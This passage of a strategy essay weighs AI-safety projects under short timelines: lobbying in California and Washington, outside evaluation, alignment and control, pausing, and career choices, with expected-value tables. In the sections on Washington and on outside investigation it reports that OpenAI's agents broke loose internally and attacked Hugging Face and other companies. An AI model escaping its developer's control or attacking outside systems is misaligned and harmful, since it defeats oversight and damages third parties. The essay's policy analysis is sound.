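Newsom has since become more active. On 18 September 2026 he gave state agencies about two months to develop recommendations on measures such as mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) reports that the recommendations reached his office on 18 November and include a cap on recursive self-improvement. They are not yet law, and advocates will have to persuade Xavier Becerra, who is about to succeed Newsom as governor.

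Jurkovic estimates that only about 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. One lobbyist's experience in Canada suggests how much another person could do. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes moving from AI safety research to lobbying for the group ControlAI and personally briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, or about eight a month. At that pace, one person would need over a year to brief all 120 California legislators, and four people would need under four months.

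But briefings are only the first step toward a binding law. ControlAI's Canadian statement became public in June 2026, 11 months after the first meeting, and over 40 parliamentarians now support it. Even this successful campaign has not produced a law.

A California law might also regulate the wrong thing. In a reply to Moses, the commenter Raemon argues that the next few AI models won't be dangerous, so safety requirements would cause only a slight delay, and that what matters is slowing down training. The objection is persuasive if Jurkovic's dates are right, since a company could pass a release test and still use the model internally for research. The US Justice Department, which has a task force that targets California's AI laws, would also oppose a binding requirement.

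If AI arrives later, the work will keep more of its value. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Washington after an incident

Jurkovic would lobby the federal government for a slowdown only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

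Most AI safety bills before Congress are more modest than pacing, according to *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026). The main exception would ban superintelligence. After a big enough shock, politicians may want something much stronger, and they will probably use a text that already exists. The Patriot Act became law within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, so anyone who starts drafting after the shock may be too late.

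Smaller policy changes don't need an incident. ethanelasky heard of draft rules that would require official AI evaluators to be for-profit organisations and bar them from taking money from funders linked to AI companies or hiring people who had recently left an AI company. Such rules might shut out METR and other experienced evaluators. An expert who gets one of these clauses changed could have a real effect within weeks.

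At its first meeting in October, the federal Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked Emil Michael to set up ways to report incidents, Hashim and Irwin write. Reporting rules would help Jurkovic's plan, because Congress can't respond to an incident that a company has kept secret.

### Measuring and investigating from outside

Companies can't rely on an agreement to slow down unless someone can check that everyone is keeping it. Jurkovic therefore wants outsiders to measure how fast AI is progressing, how much research AI does and how companies divide their computing power. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 12 weeks from the start of its visit to publication, and forecasters changed their predicted dates within days.

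Voluntary disclosure can be even quicker. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to negotiate access with an outsider before publishing its loss figures, and Anthropic published less than two weeks after OpenAI did. However, Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that such figures give competitors a clearer picture of where a company stands. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the figures are complete, so disclosure can't replace an assessment.

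Evidence of misbehaviour takes longer to come out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) traces the Hugging Face attack to May, when agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI. The agents were attacking other companies by July, and OpenAI disclosed part of what had happened at the end of that month. In August, METR's investigation showed that the events were worse than the first announcements had implied. Newsom issued his order seven weeks after the disclosure, though the attack may not have been the reason.

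Most of the delay came before outsiders knew about the incidents, so a project that helps companies notice misbehaviour sooner, or places investigators inside them in advance, would save more time than one that writes up known incidents faster. The evidence may still not persuade everyone. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

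### Aligning the first automated researchers

Jurkovic wants some people to work on alignment and control in case nobody slows AI down. Control means preventing an AI from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals. The first automated researchers matter most because they may build their own successors.

A new method has to be ready before the company trains the model it is meant for. Otherwise it may have to wait for the next model, and by then AI could be doing much of the research. A method that works on small models can also work less well on large ones, as the Claude agents' method did in Anthropic's April safety project.

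Some useful changes need no new method. A company can use more of its computing power for safety, or keep its models reasoning in text that people can read even if another form of reasoning works better. A manager could make either decision in a day, but each means giving up computing power or performance, so part of the work is persuading the company to accept that. This work suits people inside the companies who can show colleagues what a safeguard would require and what problems it would catch.

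### The case against slowing down

The most common argument against a pause is that if American companies stop for longer than their lead, a Chinese company could reach automated research first, perhaps with fewer safeguards. But Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Racing ahead would then lose the lead. The risk of theft is a good reason to improve security before training a SAR, but a Chinese company could still make progress on its own during a pause.

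They would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and point to their plan for this, *AI 2040: Plan A*. They had published it by August, with a companion post on US regulation, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Only the pause seems achievable within a year, since a treaty needs China's consent. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in the conversation with Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty.

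Enforcing a pause also gets harder over time. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so they are fairly easy to watch. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for any given capability. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. A pause that covers only large training runs might therefore hold for a year but fail after three. Slowing the research that produces better algorithms would help, but research is harder to inspect than a large data centre.

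Pausing too early has its own risks. The headline quotation from Patel's interview is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Voters who see losses from a pause but no danger may refuse a second one when it matters more. Companies would also keep collecting chips and ideas during the pause, so progress could jump when it ended.

A conditional pause, which starts when a model fails a safety test or passes a capability threshold, avoids some of this. Altman and Brockman's proposal works roughly this way. The condition has to apply inside the company, though, because a rule about public releases would not stop an unreleased model from speeding up research. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano wants to pause now and resume only when alignment and security are much better. That is safer if the tests are unreliable, but the companies would take the full loss from pausing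 immediately.

### Leave the companies or stay?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. But Jurkovic's technical proposals need staff inside those companies who will give outside assessors access and time.

Leaving an AI company does little to slow it directly. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, losing a tenth of its researchers would slow a company's software progress by only about 3%, if it takes four times the staff to match a team working at double speed. A few departures would matter more if the people leaving had rare skills. Otherwise, the better reasons to leave are that former employees can speak freely, advise governments and carry out independent assessments. The draft federal rule against hiring recent company staff would temporarily prevent them from doing some of that work.

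Staying makes most sense for someone who already influences a relevant decision, such as how much computing power goes to safety or what an assessor may see. It makes much less sense for someone who improves training code and hopes to gain influence later, since one year leaves little time for promotion. Insiders can also overrate their influence by mistaking being consulted for changing the result. They could ask which decision in the past six months would have gone differently without them.

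### Using AI to finish sooner

AI can speed up drafting, coding and analysis far more than it can speed up a vote. Suppose a policy campaign takes 12 months, with four spent on research and drafting and eight on waiting for meetings and decisions. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times as fast, the campaign still takes 8.4 months. With the same speedup, an alignment project with nine months of coding and experiments and three of other work would shrink from 12 months to 3.9, provided the experiments can run that much faster.

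The actual saving will probably be smaller, because agents' research reports are still unreliable and people have to check them. If checking took an extra two months, the alignment project would take almost six months, which is still half the original time. Campaigners can use AI to prepare several versions of a bill at once, so that a sponsor who rejects one can see another the same day.

### A three-month test

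Anyone choosing a project can ask what it will have produced in three months, who will act on that, and what will still be useful if the forecast is wrong. If the answers are bad, nine months of a one-year window still remain after those three months to do something else.

The phone campaign that Ben AI Safety is organising is unusually easy to test because it has a target for each month. The goal is 23,552 calls to California state representatives by 1 May 2027. Only 2,788 of these (12%) are due by 1 March, and nearly 60% are due in April alone. A low count in March would therefore be a good reason to stop, but a count on target would be weak evidence that the campaign will succeed. The people who have to act are easy to name. The campaign does worst on the last question, because volunteers who heard that their calls could prevent human extinction within six months may not respond to a second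 appeal in 2028.

A draft of the first shared limit is a better choice. By March, someone could write it as a short document and test it against the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Pachocki and Kaplan are the obvious people to send it to. If automated research turns out to be ten years away, companies and governments could still use a well-tested measure, and a limit tied to what a model can do would not need a new date.

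Many proposals fail on the second question. "Policymakers" is too vague an answer. Someone writing a report should be able to name an official, the decision that official will make, and roughly when they will make it.

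## Which longer projects are still worth starting, and when should plans change?

A project that takes several years may have little to show after three months, but that alone is not a reason to drop it. Starting one can make sense despite short timelines if at least one of these is true:

- It produces something useful along the way, so an early end wastes only part of the work.
- Its result still matters after AI has automated research.
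- It would do so much good in a long window that a modest chance of one is enough.

In the essay Forethought published in March, Ord lists work that often does badly over three years but very well over ten, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government. In 2009, he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined. Most new organisations don't grow like that, so his example is better evidence of how much such work can achieve than of how likely it is to succeed.

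A deliberate slowdown would make long projects more likely to finish in time than most published forecasts imply. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Suppose a five-year project has a 20% chance of finishing in time if nobody slows AI development and a 90% chance if governments do. If a slowdown has a 25% chance, the project's overall chance of finishing in time is 37.5%. To match a quick project that is certain to finish, it would then have to do about 2.7 times as much good, compared with five times if there were no chance of a slowdown.

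### What can wait for better AI

Some people think that only alignment needs work now, because nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts this argument for some problems. For example, if AI will soon be far better at finding drug candidates, searching for them by hand today adds little.

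They think other problems will arise before AI can help. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the more powerful AI that might have reversed the takeover.

In other cases, the chance to solve a problem passes before the problem arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate, and countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, so the United States and China could both gain by promising now to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has little reason to make that promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard.

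The table applies their distinction to five fields. Some of the entries are theirs and others are rough judgements.

| Field | Can mostly wait for better AI | Has to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Drafting detailed rules | Treaties, hiring, training civil servants to use AI |
| Security | Finding routine software flaws | Secure data centres, vetting staff |
| New researchers | Training in routine coding | Training people to judge AI's research |
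| Basic alignment research | Running many well-defined experiments | Choosing problems, collecting data, finding ways to check answers |
| Preparation for misuse | Searching for new drugs | Stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens |

Security work has to come early because a company can't take back a stolen model. So does work on protective equipment, because even if AI quickly designs a better mask, manufacturing and distributing it will still take time.

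It is less clear whether basic alignment research is still worth starting. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that good data and well-scoped questions can make AI useful on a problem sooner, and that even a few months could matter enormously. A theoretical project is therefore more worthwhile if it leaves behind precise questions and a way to check the answers than if most of the progress stays in one researcher's head.

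The value of training people depends on how much they can still contribute after AI has automated research. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who lacks experience of particular organisations. He guesses that it might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If he is right, experienced officials and managers will stay useful for some time. This is a weaker reason to train technical AI researchers, because AI would already have learned to do their work.

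Institutions also need plans for how to respond once a crisis has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants dealt with severe economic disruption from AI and identified the capabilities and playbooks they would need beforehand. Such games can help officials find decisions they have no plan for, but they can't show how likely a crisis is.

### How a country can keep its options open

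In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action". Because so much about the next stage of AI is unknown, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep several strategies available. RAND describes seven, including American dominance, developing superintelligence jointly with China, a verified global moratorium, and leaving safety to markets and competition.

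The best choice depends on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's programme. RAND would prepare by investing in four areas:

- AI safety, and ways to share the benefits of AI and preserve human control
- tools for monitoring AI development and verifying agreements
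- reform of the national security agencies
- the ability of citizens, companies and governments to respond to a crisis

Verification is an example of an investment that can support several strategies. A moratorium and a joint project with China would both need it, and a country trying to stay ahead would also want to know what its rivals are building. Verification methods may take years to develop. Ord tells Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half and left them where the other side's spy planes could see them, and that this idea came only after long thought.

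Clark stresses that keeping options open costs a lot of money. He compares the current American approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. The options can also conflict, since visible preparations for dominance could make China less willing to cooperate. A moratorium gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve, so a government that keeps postponing the decision may lose that option even after spending money to preserve it.

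Other RAND work takes a similar approach. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) identifies "no-regret steps" that could begin before the country chooses a full strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a strategy that concentrates on avoiding disaster during the AGI race, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace.

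One person can't prepare for everything, but can often take a small step that keeps a longer plan possible. The next three cases use invented numbers.

### A student deciding on a doctorate

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues that it can also be a poor way to learn, because students often work alone and may wait years to find out whether a project succeeded. But doctoral students do real research before they graduate, and some research careers are hard to enter without the degree.

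Suppose a student could do one unit of useful work a year in a job. With a five-year doctorate, the student would do half a unit a year during the degree and two units a year afterwards. The last column uses probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% for the three windows.

| Choice | 1-year window | 3-year window | 10-year window | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job throughout | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.95 |
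| Doctorate now | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 3.85 |
| Job for a year, then doctorate | 1 | 2 | 11.5 | 3.98 |
| Job for a year, then the better choice | 1 | 3 | 11.5 | 4.33 |

The first three choices are almost equal. The fourth assumes that after a year the student knows exactly how long the window will be, so 4.33 is the most that waiting could be worth. Even a little of that information makes the staged plan best, provided the university will hold the place for a year and the job is useful.

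The choice depends most on how much the degree would improve the student's later work. If it tripled their output, starting now would be worth 5.1, far more than the job. If it raised output by only half, the doctorate would equal the job in the ten-year window and be worth less in the others. This is easier to investigate than when superintelligence will arrive, because the student can ask people who do the work they want whether they needed the degree.

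### A policy specialist in mid-career

A government adviser might be four years away from a post with real authority. If they stay and the window lasts ten years, they will have six years in that post. If the window lasts one year, the promotion will come too late.

They could resign and join one of the campaigns that aim to slow AI development within a year. Forethought's research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* predicts that with longer timelines, governments are more likely to take control of AI projects, and AI safety advocates will lose some of their influence over the companies. A later arrival of AI would therefore make a government career more valuable and contacts at today's leading companies less valuable.

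A compromise is a six-month secondment to a team that works on AI, with a right to return. They could plan the response to an AI incident, or get colleagues access to secure AI tools. Even if this delays the promotion by six months, they would lose only 8% of their time in the senior post in the ten-year window. In the one-year window, the secondment may be the most useful thing they do.

The answer changes if they can name an important decision due within the year and an official who would listen to them about it. In that case, they should consider moving full-time as soon as possible. Otherwise, resigning gives up a good position for very little benefit. If they stay, they should avoid tying their reputation to the current government, because quite different people may be in charge by 2035.

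### A researcher two years into a long project

The researcher cannot recover the two years already spent, so they matter only because the project now needs three more years instead of five.

Suppose the finished project would be worth 12 units, and there is a 60% chance that the window stays open for three more years. Working straight through is worth 7.2. The researcher could instead spend the next three months publishing the usable results, the data and a list of precise open questions, worth 4 units on their own. If there is a 95% chance of publishing those in time, and a 58% chance of then finishing the rest, the total is

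0.95 × 4 + 0.58 × 8 = 8.4

The three-month delay is worth it because it protects a third of the project's value. Afterwards, finishing would add about 4.6 units, so the researcher should switch only to something worth more than that.

That conclusion depends on whether AI will soon be able to do the remaining work. If an automated researcher could do it in a week in 2029, most of the person's effort would only bring the result forward by a few months. In that case, they should publish the open questions and switch to another project. The exception is a result that people need before they build the automated researcher, such as a method for checking whether it is honest.

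### Savings, health and choices that are hard to undo

Narayanan says that people who expect AI to replace their work may try to build wealth quickly, but warns that they could miss an unusually good time to learn. He says people who expect AI to amplify their work should build skills that complement AI. Most people can work on both wealth and skills to some extent.

Even the shortest timelines leave a real chance of an ordinary working life and retirement. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that their savings will become worthless to them, saving still has 70% of its usual expected benefit. AI could also cause a long period of unemployment without making money useless, which is a reason to hold more in reserve.

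The same uncertainty is a reason not to give up sleep, exercise or medical care for a year of emergency work, since the year may turn into ten. Decisions about children, marriage or where to live last much longer than most forecasts, so people should make them mainly for the reasons they would have had anyway, and not in the week of an alarming report. Anyone who can't sleep or work because of these forecasts should talk to a doctor or someone they trust.

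### How long the next stage should be

A long project is safer if each stage ends with something that other people can use. One reasonable rule is to choose a stage that has an 80% chance of finishing before the window closes. If the chance of closure is the same every year, the longest such stage, in years, is

ln(0.8) ÷ ln(1 − yearly chance of closure)

| Yearly chance that the window closes | Longest stage |
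|---|---|
| 5% | 52 months |
| 10% | 25 months |
| 20% | 12 months |
| 30% | 8 months |
| 40% | 5 months |

The rule limits only the length of each stage, so someone who puts the yearly chance at 20% can still start a five-year project if they can divide it into useful parts of a year or less.

### Signs to choose in advance

People can decide now which measurements would change their estimate. The factors in this table are judgements, and they apply to the odds that the window closes within a year.

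| Measurement | Latest result | Double the odds if | Halve the odds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | Over 80% in February 2027 | Under 50% in February 2027 |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone | 46%, November 2026 | Over 80% in July 2027 | Under 60% in July 2027 |
| Outside estimate of acceleration at a company other than Anthropic | None comparable to METR's | 2× or more | Under 1.3× |
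| Experts' grades for agents' open-ended research papers | 1 and 2 out of 6 | Most reach the conference standard | Next generation of models fails in the same ways |

The thresholds for the first two measurements come from extending their recent trends. An S-shaped curve through Claude's February and August shares reaches about 92% in February 2027. The same method puts the success rate of OpenAI's agents at about 71% in July.

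A starting estimate of a 20% yearly chance equals odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds raises the chance to 33% and shortens the longest stage from 12 months to about seven. Halving them lowers the chance to 11% and lengthens the stage to about 23 months. The first two measurements come from companies rating their own agents, so if they move together they should count as one sign. A missing figure shouldn't count in either direction, because a company may withhold it for commercial reasons.

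A binding slowdown would move the deadline directly. If the leading developers verifiably stopped for 18 months, most plans could run up to 18 months longer, though the extension should be shorter if research on better algorithms continued. A proposed slowdown or a two-week pause would not justify any extension.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that society agree in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Gradual progress might otherwise never seem serious enough to act on. But society would also need to agree on how to measure the trigger. Kwa's uplift estimate implies that Anthropic had passed it by the second quarter of 2026, yet Claude still led well under half of the work in August.

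### When to leave the plan alone

Reviews could take place every March and September. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028, when the third review would take place. At each review, the person writes down their new estimate, the evidence behind it and what they expect to see by the next one.

Plans are worth reconsidering between reviews if someone outside the company confirms one of the chosen signs or if an important opportunity will disappear before the next review. Forethought's essay also recommends spending less time on daily AI news, since who is ahead this week matters little to a plan that has to work in many possible futures.

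Switching projects also takes time. If each switch requires three months of handover and learning, someone who switched after each of Jurkovic's two revisions in 2026 would have lost half a year.

Losing the same three months matters more when time is short. With three years left, new work has to be about 1.1 times as valuable per month as the old work to make up for the loss. With one year left, it has to be 1.3 times as valuable, and with six months left, twice as valuable. Someone who becomes convinced that very little time remains should therefore first check whether they can finish something they have already started.
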